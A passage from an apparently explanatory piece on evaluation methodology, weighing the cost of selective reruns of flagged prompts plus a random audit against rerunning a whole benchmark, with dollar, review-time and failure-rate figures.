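The audit more than doubles the number of reruns but finds only about four more fragile prompts. Its main benefit is helping the team estimate how many more remain to be found. That estimate is about 40, because each prompt the audit finds represents about ten unflagged prompts.

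The reruns would cost about $130, $340 and $2,250 at $0.45 per run, the price implied by the earlier figure for SWE-bench Verified. Paying people to read the responses may cost more, since the 153 flagged and audited responses would take almost 13 hours at five minutes each.

Selective reruns save more runs as failures become rarer. At Gemma's failure rate of 0.63%, 1,000 prompts would produce about six flags and 32 reruns. A 10% audit would add almost 500 reruns, mostly of prompts that rarely or never fail. Rerunning each audited prompt only once would take about 100 runs, but the team would be more likely to miss occasional failures.

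As calculated earlier, a team that only wants a more precise failure rate gets more from running the whole evaluation a second time. Selective reruns with an audit are worth the money when the team also needs to know which prompts fail and roughly how many failing prompts it has missed.
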